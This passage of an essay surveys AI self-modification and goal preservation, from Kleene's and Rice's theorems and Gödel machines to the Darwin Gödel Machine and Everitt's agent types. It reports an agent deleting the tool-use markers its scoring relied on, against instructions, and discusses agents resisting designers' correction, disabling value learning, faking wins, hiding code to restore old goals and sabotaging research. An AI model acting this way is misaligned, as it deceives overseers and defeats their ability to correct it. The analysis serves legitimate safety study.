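Strawson's regress limits how far a mind can be the author of its changes, but Leo's case shows that it doesn't limit how much the mind can change. Neither better tools nor better self-knowledge would remove the limit on authorship. Even a mind that had no innate drives and could see all its preferences must have learned its values, and it couldn't have used values it already had to choose the first ones.

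Being fully aware of a choice doesn't make it entirely your own, though many people feel that it does. Strawson describes someone on the way to buy a cake with her last ten pounds who meets a charity collector on the steps of the shop. It seems to her that what she does next is completely up to her, and Strawson grants that this feeling is powerful and may survive any argument against it. But however clearly she sees her situation, she decides as she does because of features that she didn't ultimately give herself. A deeper self, separate from her character, that surveyed her desires and made the decision wouldn't change this. It would also decide as it did because of how it was, and it wouldn't have made itself that way.

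The commenter's agent with the debugger is in the same position. Even if it could read and edit all its goals, it would need some idea of what "best" means before it could pick the utility function that served it best. That first idea would have to come from its designers, its training or chance. The agent might later replace that idea too and, like Leo, end up with none of the preferences it started with.

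Nora has less control over her preferences than this agent, because she can neither feel the circuits that make sugar rewarding nor alter them precisely. Scientists may one day solve both problems. She could then decide whether sweetness should keep tasting good, but she would have to base that decision on concerns she never chose, such as her health and her suppers with her family.

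## What does an agent learn by reading its own code?

The commenter's agent with the debugger would have a complete and exact record of its own workings, which Nora lacks. Premise 7 assumes that such a record would show the agent all of its motives. Long before anyone could build such an agent, logicians found that a program can have its entire code, but that there is no general method for working out what code does.

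### How a program can contain its own text

It may seem that nothing can contain a full description of itself, since the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. A short instruction shows otherwise:

Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who obeys this ends up with exactly the same text. The quoted half describes only the unquoted half, and obeying the instruction supplies the rest. The same trick works in the programming language Python:

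`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The program stores some text under the name s, then prints that text with a quoted copy of it inserted at %r. The doubled % prints as a single %. The output matches the program character for character.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem. Let P be any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some other data y. Then there is a program e such that, for every y,

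e(y) = P(e, y).

Whatever P does with a program's text, e does with its own. If P counts the characters in a text, e counts its own characters. If P changes one line of a text and runs the result, e runs an altered version of itself. Kleene's theorem therefore shows that a program can have complete access to its own code without contradiction. In practice, programs usually just open the file that contains their code, which Nora can't do because her brain has no such file.

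### No general test of what programs do

An agent can have a program's text and still not know what the program will do. Suppose the agent wants a checker that can take any program and correctly report whether it will ever print the word "tea". By Kleene's recursion theorem, someone could write a program that obtains its own text, runs the checker on it, and prints "tea" if the checker answers "no" and nothing if it answers "yes". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

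Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For any proposed checker, there is a program that runs the checker on its own code, then imitates a program with the property or one without it, whichever makes the verdict false. Rice's theorem covers properties such as never giving a dangerous reply, but not properties of the text, such as being under a hundred lines long.

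The theorem doesn't make any particular program unknowable. A program whose only instruction is to print "tea" obviously prints "tea". A checker could be right about millions of programs and output "don't know" for the rest, and engineers who need certainty can write programs in a form that is easy to analyse. Real computers also have finite memory, so a program running on one without outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. A much larger computer could in principle work out which, but this is of little practical use because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

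An agent might therefore understand itself quite well if its designers kept it simple. It would have more trouble with the commenter's plan to compare various utility functions and pick the best, because it would need to know what it would do with each one, and it has no method that works for all of them.

### Predicting its own choice

Suppose an agent predicts whether it will order tea or coffee, then orders the other one. Its prediction is bound to be wrong. If it tries to predict its order by simulating an exact copy of itself, the copy has to simulate another copy, and so on, so the simulation never finishes and the agent never orders.

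An outside observer could predict this agent perfectly if she didn't tell it the prediction. The agent can't predict itself because its own forecast is one of the causes of its choice. Most agents aren't so contrary. One that always orders the cheapest drink can predict its order by comparing the prices, though by then it has more or less made the decision.

The commenter's debugger has a related problem. When the agent copies itself, the copy is identical, but after watching the copy choose, the agent knows what it would have done without looking, which the copy didn't know. For many choices this makes no difference. Nora would probably still want cake after learning that an exact duplicate of her had just bought some. It matters more when an agent examines its goals to decide whether to keep them, because the point of looking is to let the result affect the decision.

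### The Gödel machine

An agent could improve itself without understanding every possible program, by making only the changes it can prove are good. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, worked out this idea in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with a program for solving problems, a utility function and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its initial code and what it knows about its environment. In a later essay, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that including axioms about the machine's own code "is possible without circularity", as one would expect from Kleene's theorem.

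Another part of the code, the proof searcher, works through possible rewrites and possible proofs about them. The machine makes a rewrite only when it has proved that

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of carrying on and continuing to search.

Suppose the machine earns a point for every list it sorts, and its current method takes about n² steps to sort n items, or about a million steps for 1,000 items. The proof searcher finds a method that takes about n × log₂ n steps, or roughly 10,000 for the same list. The machine switches if it can prove that the new method always works and that it will sort more lists by switching now than by continuing to look for a better method.

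The second half of the inequality is the basis for Schmidhuber's claim that each rewrite is globally optimal, not just a small improvement that blocks a larger one. But the rewrite is optimal only as far as the machine can prove from its axioms. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* acknowledges that the machine can make only improvements whose usefulness is provable, and a very good rewrite may have no proof. People often make useful changes without proof, as Nora did when she started walking home by another street.

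A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher, but it judges every rewrite by its current utility function. Complete access to its code therefore doesn't give it a standard for judging revisions that is independent of its present preferences. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) argues that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to change their utility functions won't choose to.

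### Trusting an equally capable successor

Proof runs into a further difficulty when an agent wants to build a successor that reasons as well as it does. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that will follow the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check every action of the successor in advance, or it would hardly need a successor, so it tries a general argument:

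1. The successor will act only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove step 2 from T. T proves that 0 isn't equal to 1, so if it could also prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove that "0 = 1" isn't one of them. T would then have proved its own consistency, and Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms of this kind can do that if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. In 1955 Martin Löb proved the stronger result that, for any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T already proves S. The agent could therefore prove that its successor's proof of S would guarantee S only if the agent could already prove S itself.

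Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. It also affects an agent that plans to go on reasoning tomorrow, because the agent has to trust its future self in the same way. Adding step 2 to the axioms doesn't help, because the resulting stronger set can prove that T is sound but can't prove its own soundness. An agent using the stronger axioms could approve a successor that used T, but that successor could approve only a weaker one, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

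Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. In Benja Fallenstein's method, the axioms contain an unspecified whole number k, and the agent may assume that whatever the same axioms prove about k is true of k − 1. This weaker form of trust lets the agent and its successor use the same axioms. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) replaced proof with probability. Their procedure, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It can come to assign a high probability to the consistency of its axioms without proving it, and it comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. But its guarantees apply in the long run, which is not enough for an agent that must soon decide whether to switch on a successor.

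The Löbian obstacle limits what an agent can prove about a successor, but the successor can be safe even without a proof. People trust their own reasoning without being able to prove that it is sound. An agent could do the same, but it would be relying on an assumption that it can't derive from its code.

### Policies without names

No agent can have every possible policy available to it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a counting argument, though its main theorems are about goal change. A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history. In the paper's model, each action includes picking a name from a list, and the policy with that name takes over at the next step.

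Suppose the list contains three policy names. The agent's history now includes which of the three it picked last, so a policy must give a response to each of three cases. Even with only two possible responses, tea and coffee, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies, too many for three names. If the list grows to eight names, a policy must cover eight cases, and there are 2⁸ = 256 policies. With N names there are at least 2ᴺ policies, which is always more than N, even when N is infinite. Everitt and colleagues conclude that "some policies will necessarily lack names."

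The policy "do the opposite of whatever the policy I last picked would do now" cannot have a name. If it had one, an agent that picked that name would then have to do the opposite of what it was doing, which is the same problem as in the contrary drinker example.

The limit applies to every mind that chooses its policies this way, but it restricts a computer very little. If the names are the texts of all possible programs, every policy that a program can carry out has a name, so the limit excludes only policies that the agent couldn't have followed anyway.

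### Code and weights

The agents in these theorems have goals written somewhere in their code, but present-day language models don't. The program that runs such a model can be a few hundred lines long, and it mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Nearly everything particular to the model, including any preferences it has, depends on its weights. A model of moderate size has 27 billion weights, and a person reading one a second without stopping would need more than 850 years to read them all. None of them has a label such as "likes to finish the task". In this respect, having the code and the weights is rather like having a very detailed scan of one's own brain.

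In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a language model of this size household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Between work periods, which they call "days," the model had a "night" to improve itself. It could read all of its weights, change most of them, and run tests comparing its edited and unedited versions.

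On the second of four nights, the model found its problem in the record of its behaviour. Of 4,418 steps in its practice tasks, 1,366 had ended without any action because it had kept reasoning until it reached the reply length limit. It then looked for a pattern in its internal activity that distinguished overlong replies from short ones. Its first edit was in the wrong place, and a later one pushed in the wrong direction. After 13 tests it had an edit that worked, and this edit passed a final check on 256 practice tasks the model had not had access to before.

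The edited model completed 45.2% of new tasks, against 41.6% for the original, and the share of wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5%. The other three nights produced no edits worth keeping. Smaller models did worse. One with 9 billion weights edited itself without testing the result, and its edit failed the final check. Fan and colleagues describe their results as continual self-improvement, which is too strong a term for one successful edit in four nights.

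The model had access to all its weights but still had to find out what was wrong by observing itself, guessing and experimenting. This is third-person self-knowledge, much like Nora's when she keeps a diary of her cravings or tries a drug to see what happens. We need different evidence, from language models' reports about themselves, to tell whether they also have anything like introspection.

Still, the model had great advantages over Nora, because it could do things that no one can do with a brain. It could test an edited copy against the original on the same tasks, with the same random numbers, and undo any change exactly. Another 27-billion-weight model, described in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), repaired a badly damaged copy of itself without seeing the original weights, and restored more than 80% of the original accuracy on a set of image tasks.

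### What self-editing systems change

Most self-editing systems rewrite the ordinary code around a model and leave its weights unchanged. The best-known is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It tries changes out instead of requiring proof that they will help, because for most changes such a proof is impossible in practice. A new testing tool, for example, might help one model and make another perform worse.

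The system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to fix software. The agent studies the logs of its own attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy still runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive. The system then picks agents from the archive to produce further copies, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Weaker agents can also be picked, so a version that is worse than its parent can still have descendants. The best agent had two such versions among its ancestors.

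After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on one set of programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another. The agents had learned to edit particular lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The language model never changed, and any preferences it had were in weights the agents couldn't edit. Their edits resemble Nora's decision to stop keeping biscuits in the house, which was the shallowest of the four kinds of revision.

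Later systems can change more of themselves. Live-SWE-Agent builds itself new tools while working on a problem, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure for producing changes editable too. In earlier designs, a fixed program improved the agent. Adding a second program to improve the first only moves the problem up a level, since the second program is then fixed, and the regress is much like Strawson's. A hyperagent avoids this because it is a single program that can rewrite all of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting.

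Practice on some tasks can help a hyperagent write better programs for a different one. After practising on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, hyperagents were set to produce programs for grading mathematics. Within 50 rounds their best programs scored 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of an unpractised hyperagent scored 0. An unpractised hyperagent starts at 0 partly because it gives its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain may come from fixing that. But most of the benefit remained when the researchers transferred only the part of the hyperagent that makes changes, which suggests that the hyperagents had become better at improving programs.

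Hyperagents still can't change the tasks, the scoring or the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues say that every system built in practice has some fixed boundary, such as its objective. They hope to leave less fixed, and in a preliminary experiment they let the system change how it picks agents to copy. The hyperagents designed rewards for simulated robots, not for themselves.

In other recent work, the objective also comes from outside the agent. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model edits its own weights to meet a goal someone stated in ordinary language. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent's instructions specify which ability it should improve and forbid it to modify the tests.

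An agent may disable a check on its behavior even when told not to change it. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. The code recorded special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and the scoring program used these markers to detect false claims. One agent soon got a perfect score of 2.0 without solving the problem. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. Another agent made some real progress and scored 1.67.

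The first agent interfered with the evidence its scoring rule relied on, but it didn't change the rule itself, so its objective stayed the same. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the scoring program, so the researchers hid it from them. In this case, giving agents more access to their own code made them worse at what their designers wanted.

None of these systems has replaced the standard used to judge its changes. Their designers put that standard out of reach, so the experiments can't show what a system would do with full access to it. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent may adopt temporary, reversible goals that serve its founding mission but needs its owner's approval to change that mission.

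## Would an agent that could rewrite its goals do so?

Researchers have had to use argument and mathematics to work out what an agent would do if it could rewrite the standard by which it judges its own changes. Most writers on the long-term risks of AI expect a rational agent to leave its final goals unchanged.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them. Muehlhauser quoted Bostrom's version of this argument in his reply to Wang.

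Suppose an agent wants only to maximize the number of paperclips and is considering whether to want thumbtacks instead. It predicts that there will eventually be 10³² paperclips if it keeps its current goal and 10³⁰ if it switches. Switching would mean 99% fewer paperclips. It might also produce 10⁴⁰ thumbtacks, but the agent doesn't yet care about thumbtacks, so they don't affect its decision.

This agent can see and change its goal, but has no reason to change it. Nora was in a similar position when she refused to end her conflict over cake by ceasing to care about her health.

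The commenter thought that one of people's final goals is to keep their final goals, and that a machine need not have this goal. The paperclip agent doesn't have it, but still protects its interest in paperclips as a means of getting more paperclips, just as it might protect its factories. Premise 7 is therefore incomplete, because an agent can have a strong reason to keep its goals even if keeping them isn't one of its final goals.

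A very intelligent agent would not necessarily give up a goal that seems silly to us. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it finds that it makes bad predictions about biology, it will want to correct them, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But if it examines its desire for giant cheesecakes, it will find that the desire leads to giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants. There is no reason to assume that it would get bored of baking them, as a person might.

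### Three ways to score the future

Everitt and colleagues put the goal-preservation argument into mathematical form. They used a model in which the agent makes two choices at every step: an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and the utility function that will guide it from the next step on. If it chooses the function it already has, its goal stays the same. A utility function gives each step a score, s, between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, counting later ones for less:

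V = s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …

Here γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9 and every step scores 1, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible.

In one example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility function is the reward it gets for making legal moves and winning. It then discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function to "return 1" by typing a certain command instead of a move. The new function gives every situation the top score.

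Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it scores the future. Suppose its original utility function would give it an average of 0.5 per move if it kept playing properly, but only 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess and moved carelessly. With γ at 0.9, three kinds of agent would value the next move and everything after it as follows.

| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of "return 1" |
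|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how the change would affect its actions | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, but the realistic agent doesn't. The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting its goal, so it might do so for no reason and then perform badly.

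Everitt and his collaborators prove that the pattern is general. A hedonistic agent can do no better than switch to a utility function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent values a plan the same however the plan would change the agent. A realistic agent that starts with the best available policy will adopt only policies that choose equally good actions by its original utility function. It can still rewrite itself in other ways, for example to search for moves faster. Everitt and his collaborators note that Hibbard's earlier proof showed only that at least one of the best policies makes no changes to the agent, which is also true of ignorant agents.

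The result for realistic agents is nearly true by definition, because such an agent maximizes its original utility function while accounting for the effects of self-modification. The theorems about the other two kinds of agent are more useful, since a designer who hadn't thought about self-modification could easily build one of them.

The commenter imagined an agent comparing utility functions and picking the one that served it best. A hedonistic agent would pick one that anything satisfies, and a realistic agent would keep the one it already has, so neither would find a worthwhile new goal.

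A realistic agent will still resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong utility function. If they meant it to learn their values over time, it may turn off the learning, because any later standard is a mistake by its present one. The theorem also allows the chess agent to tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins. The agent can do this without changing its goal, because its utility function counts rewards and a false win brings as much reward as a real one.

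### When changing a goal serves the goal

The paperclip agent kept its goal because changing it would have meant fewer paperclips. By the same reasoning, it should change its goal if doing so would mean more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe three exceptions that Omohundro had already recognized. An agent might have a preference about the form of its own utility function, need to save the memory the function takes up, or want to influence other agents. They add Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to be stupid.

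Omohundro's third exception has the widest consequences. Suppose the paperclip agent promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Her help is worth 10 million paperclips to the agent, and giving her the reward would mean 3 million fewer. Once she has helped, the agent gains nothing by keeping its promise. Alice can see this, so she refuses to help. But if the agent visibly rewrites its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, she can trust it. The agent then ends up 7 million paperclips ahead by the standard of its original goal.

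An agent that could rewrite its goals could earn the billionaire's money in Kavka's toxin puzzle by giving itself a strong desire to drink the toxin, and so forming a real intention to drink it.

Miller and his co-authors give three conditions that cover most cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
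2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

An agent far more powerful than everyone else doesn't meet the second condition, so it would probably keep its original goal. An agent with rivals of similar strength might change its goals a good deal. For instance, it could make itself hate giving in to blackmail so that nobody would bother to threaten it.

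Such changes can backfire. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100, one that can't bear to accept less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both have made themselves this way, they will both get nothing. An agent that makes itself unable to lie can also end up worse off. If it is defending a castle and is willing to say so whenever the castle is strong, attackers will take its silence as a sign that the castle is weak.

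The agent would do better still if it could pretend to have changed. It might hide a program in its code that would later restore the old goal. Once the agent really had the new goal, though, it would have reason to find and delete that program.

Miller and colleagues describe a case in which a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and to make it binding, each rewrites itself to value both products equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They calculate that with its help they could make enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although it approved of both changes by the values it held at the time.

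Leo the lawyer also lost all of his original goals this way, one reasonable step at a time. The paperclip agent could have protected itself by adding to its first change a rule against any later change that was worse by its original standard. But its ally might then have trusted it less, since an agent that still judges changes by its old goal has not fully adopted the new one.

If there were many equally advanced agents, and any that were even slightly less competitive died out, the pressure to change their goals could become extreme. Any agent that gave a little more weight to being a good ally and a little less to paperclips would have an advantage over the others. Unless they all agreed to stop, they would give up almost everything they had originally cared about. Miller and his co-authors think the survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function.

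These are thought experiments, and they depend on agents being able to prove to one another what they want. They show that the goal-preservation argument rules out only changes that look worse by a rational agent's present goal. The agent may still end up with very different goals through changes that looked better.

### Small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that always choose the best option, which no real agent does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when an agent may choose any plan whose total value is within a small amount, ε, of the best.

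This can still lead to disaster, because the agent discounts the future and treats a distant loss as small. With γ at 0.9, losing everything from step 45 on is a loss of 10 when measured at that step, but only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, when measured from the first step. If ε is 0.1, the agent might rewrite itself into something that abandons its goal completely at step 45. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would still choose in its old way at step 45, and almost as well as ever.

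In general, the most that such an agent can expect to lose by step t, judged by its original goal, is the smaller of

ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ).

The first expression grows exponentially. In this example it starts at 0.1, passes 1 at step 23, and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 45.

Errors of knowledge are less dangerous in this model. Suppose an agent always chooses the best action according to its own utility function, but that function differs from the correct one by up to 0.01 at each step. The agent can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit is the same at every step. Its errors don't build up because it has no reason to adopt a change that looks worse by its nearly correct utility function. The same is true of an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the world.

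The exponential loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody steps in to correct the agent. The loss is also small by the standard of someone who really cares less about the distant future. It matters if the designers cared about the long run and used discounting only to make the calculations easier.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) points out that a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world itself, so every agent must rely on an imperfect one. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal might therefore change it without expecting to, much as the Parkinson's patients who began to gamble did when they took their drug.

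This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because in the models from both Everitt's and Tětek's groups, the agent knows exactly which of its choices will rewrite it and how. Everitt and his collaborators consider this a limitation and hope that later work will remove it. Until then, the theorems cover changes an agent makes to itself deliberately, and we can learn very little from them about accidental ones.

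Dennis also doubts that real agents would always pick the option with the highest expected utility. An agent short of time may settle for an option that is good enough, and one that dislikes risk may turn down the option with the best average outcome. Either could change its utility function on purpose, even if it predicted slightly more utility from leaving the function alone.

### What counts as the same goal?

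In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) rejects the conclusion that a rational agent would keep its final goal. He observes that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance. A self-driving car is autonomous in this sense, though it can't decide to give up driving and pursue something else. Philosophers usually mean the stronger capacity to decide on one's own goals, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. Totschnig argues that a general AI could have this capacity, because it might modify its final goal as it came to understand the world better.

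Part of Totschnig's case, according to Dennis, is that neither "make paperclips" nor "serve humanity" is as definite as it sounds. An agent told to make paperclips may start with a rough idea of them as bent pieces of steel wire. Later it learns about plastic clips, and about clips too small to hold any paper. It then has to decide whether it cares about the shape, the material or the purpose. Totschnig finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent agent could be unable to rethink what a paperclip is.

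A defender of goal preservation might say that the agent is only clarifying its goal, which is reasonable when the old goal settles the question, but here it may not. If the agent has never distinguished a paperclip's shape from its purpose, counting paperclips won't settle which to count by. Carlsmith's altruist had a similar problem with the novel, because her present views about reflection didn't settle whether she should read it. So "keep your goal" is an ambiguous instruction for any agent that is still learning.

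It doesn't follow that an agent could reason its way from wanting paperclips to wanting justice. Dennis also finds it hard to imagine an agent so intelligent and so rigid, but she isn't convinced that this difficulty proves such an agent impossible.

Totschnig thinks an agent's values guide its choice of goals and give those goals their authority. Dennis considers how a programmer might build this. A machine could have a low-level goal of making paperclips and, above it, the value of serving humanity. Once the world had enough paperclips, the higher level would replace that goal with a more useful one. The machine would change its goals often, but the function at the top would stay fixed. Adding another level to choose that function would lead to Strawson's regress.

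Dennis is less troubled by this than Totschnig would be. She thinks a machine that flexibly took up and dropped projects for the good of humanity might reasonably count as fully autonomous, even if its highest standard never changed. Most people would probably describe it that way. People seem to want "autonomy" to mean both freedom to change one's goals and freedom from standards one didn't choose, but only the first is possible.

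An agent might also turn against a goal because of where it came from. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that an AI that can reflect on itself could ask how it acquired its goals and whether it endorses them. If people had controlled it by overly coercive means, it might decide that it doesn't endorse them. The pure paperclip maximizer couldn't reach this conclusion, since it wouldn't mind coercion that led to more paperclips. An agent would also need to care about something else, such as its own independence, which would make it more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

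### Minds without a fixed goal

An agent with only one goal has nothing to judge that goal by except the goal itself. Some critics of goal preservation doubt that intelligent minds would have only one goal.

In Muehlhauser and Wang's exchange, Wang thought that the goals a system acquired through experience could come to dominate its original ones. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives an everyday example of this in people. Someone who drives to the supermarket only to buy groceries may grow fond of the route after a hundred trips, and feel a little sad about losing it when she moves to another city. She has come to value the drive for itself without deciding to.

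Muehlhauser's reply, that an agent has reason to protect its final goals, explains why an agent might want to prevent this but doesn't show that it could. If a system learns what to pursue with the same machinery it uses to learn everything else, it may be unable to freeze its goals without also freezing much of its intelligence. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent can turn off its value learning with little loss because their model keeps the utility function separate from everything else. Whether a capable mind needs that separation is an open engineering question, and the goal-preservation argument assumes an answer to it.

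The blogger nostalgebraist challenged that assumption in a 2022 essay, "why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?". The essay describes a "wrapper-mind", in which a fixed goal sits outside the mind's intelligence, which serves the goal but can never revise it. Humans, the most capable general thinkers we know of, don't seem to work this way. They argue about what to pursue and sometimes change their minds. Their example shows that a capable mind doesn't need a fixed goal, but not that most capable minds would lack one, or that a mind without one would stay that way once it could edit itself.

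Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human goals are messy. People have gone from not caring about slavery, because its victims belonged to another group, to thinking it mattered, and this looks like a change in what they cared about for its own sake. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to start with a tangle of drives and to use some of them to revise others until it reaches a state it no longer wants to change. They argue that the drives doing the revising would be the AI's own. Natural selection built people to spread their genes, but people who reflect on their lives seldom decide to spend all their time at a sperm or egg donation clinic. Similarly, an AI might understand exactly what its designers had wanted and not care about it.

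An AI that reflected on its goals could even remove a drive that people would like it to keep. Curiosity helps an animal learn, but an AI could calculate how much a piece of information was worth to it. If it didn't value curiosity for its own sake, it might replace the drive with the calculation. People do value curiosity for its own sake, so they have a reason to keep it even when it isn't useful.

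*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, applies this reasoning to the hope that a more intelligent AI would become kinder. Some people do become kinder as they grow wiser, but a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined might only become more dangerous. An AI would correct whatever it currently saw as a flaw. This is a good reason not to assume that greater intelligence would make an AI kind, but it doesn't establish what an AI trained on a great deal of human writing would see as a flaw.

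On this view, the end result may depend on small accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their outlook to a thought they had when they were about six, and who doubt that they would have had the same thought, with the same effect, a few days later. Such memories are weak evidence, since people are often wrong about what shaped them. But Ana's choice between touring and staying with her parents shows how a small accident could matter, because the order in which she learned two facts determined which desire prevailed.

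### Declining to improve

An agent that wants to keep its goals should also be careful about making itself more intelligent, in case doing so changes them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that this risk would often stop an AI from improving itself, because a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people.

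An AI can come into conflict with its successor even if it copies its own goal into the new system. Suppose it finds the objective its designers programmed, the rule that scored it during training, and gives its successor the same one. If that objective rewards each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for steel, and the more capable one will win.

The programmed objective may also differ from the goal the AI learned. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were now useless. It seemed to have learned to value keys as well as chests.

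An AI trained to make paperclips might come to love bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same objective, the successor might discover that casting clips is more efficient, and come to love casting instead. The designers would consider the successor an improvement, but it would be a failure by the first AI's standard. The first AI can't easily prevent this by copying its love of bending into the successor, because that love is spread across billions of weights that it can't interpret.

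Salib argues that whether an AI will improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: making the improvements, recognizing their danger, and ensuring that the improved version shares its goals. If it gains the third ability early enough, it can improve itself safely. If it recognizes the danger first, it will wait. Salib considers the second case much more likely, because most people can understand why a more powerful AI might be dangerous, few can build one better than those that exist, and nobody knows how to guarantee its goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs are roughly as capable as humans, at least if the AIs can influence it.

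This conclusion depends on how an AI weighs the odds. Suppose it could make a million paperclips by itself, while a successor would make 100 million if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. An agent that maximized the expected number of paperclips would build the successor if it thought the chance of a shared goal was better than 1 in 100. It might accept worse odds if it expected its developers to replace it soon. Salib does consider replacement, but as a reason for AIs to sabotage human research.

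An AI might also improve itself because someone told it to. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reports that AI companies have begun to pursue systems that design their own successors. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so without further help. When he asked it to improve the result, it readily tried one change after another. This is only slight evidence against Salib, because the new model was much less capable than the AI that built it and so did not threaten whatever goals that AI had.

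## What do today's AI systems know about their own preferences?

Everitt and colleagues' agents can look up their own utility function, but a language model has no such function. It will still answer if asked what it prefers, but the answer alone is weak evidence that it knows. Its training data includes many descriptions of people introspecting, so it could describe its motives convincingly without any access to them.

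Researchers use much the same test as Nisbett and Wilson, checking whether a model's report about itself is more accurate than an outsider's. They call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines it strictly. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself only if it can reliably work out that fact because its internal state encodes it, and an observer who sees only the model's input and output text can't.

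### What a model can put into words

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which change with each token while the model's weights stay the same.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the activations that a model can report, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ they calculated

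J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) stands for the activations at that layer and h(final) for those at the last layer, which determine the next word. The fraction measures how much a tiny change at layer ℓ alters the last layer, either at the same point in the text or further on. Averaging over a thousand varied texts picks out patterns that make the model readier to say a certain word in general. At any moment only a couple of dozen of these patterns are strongly active, and the researchers call the part of the activations that they make up the J-space.

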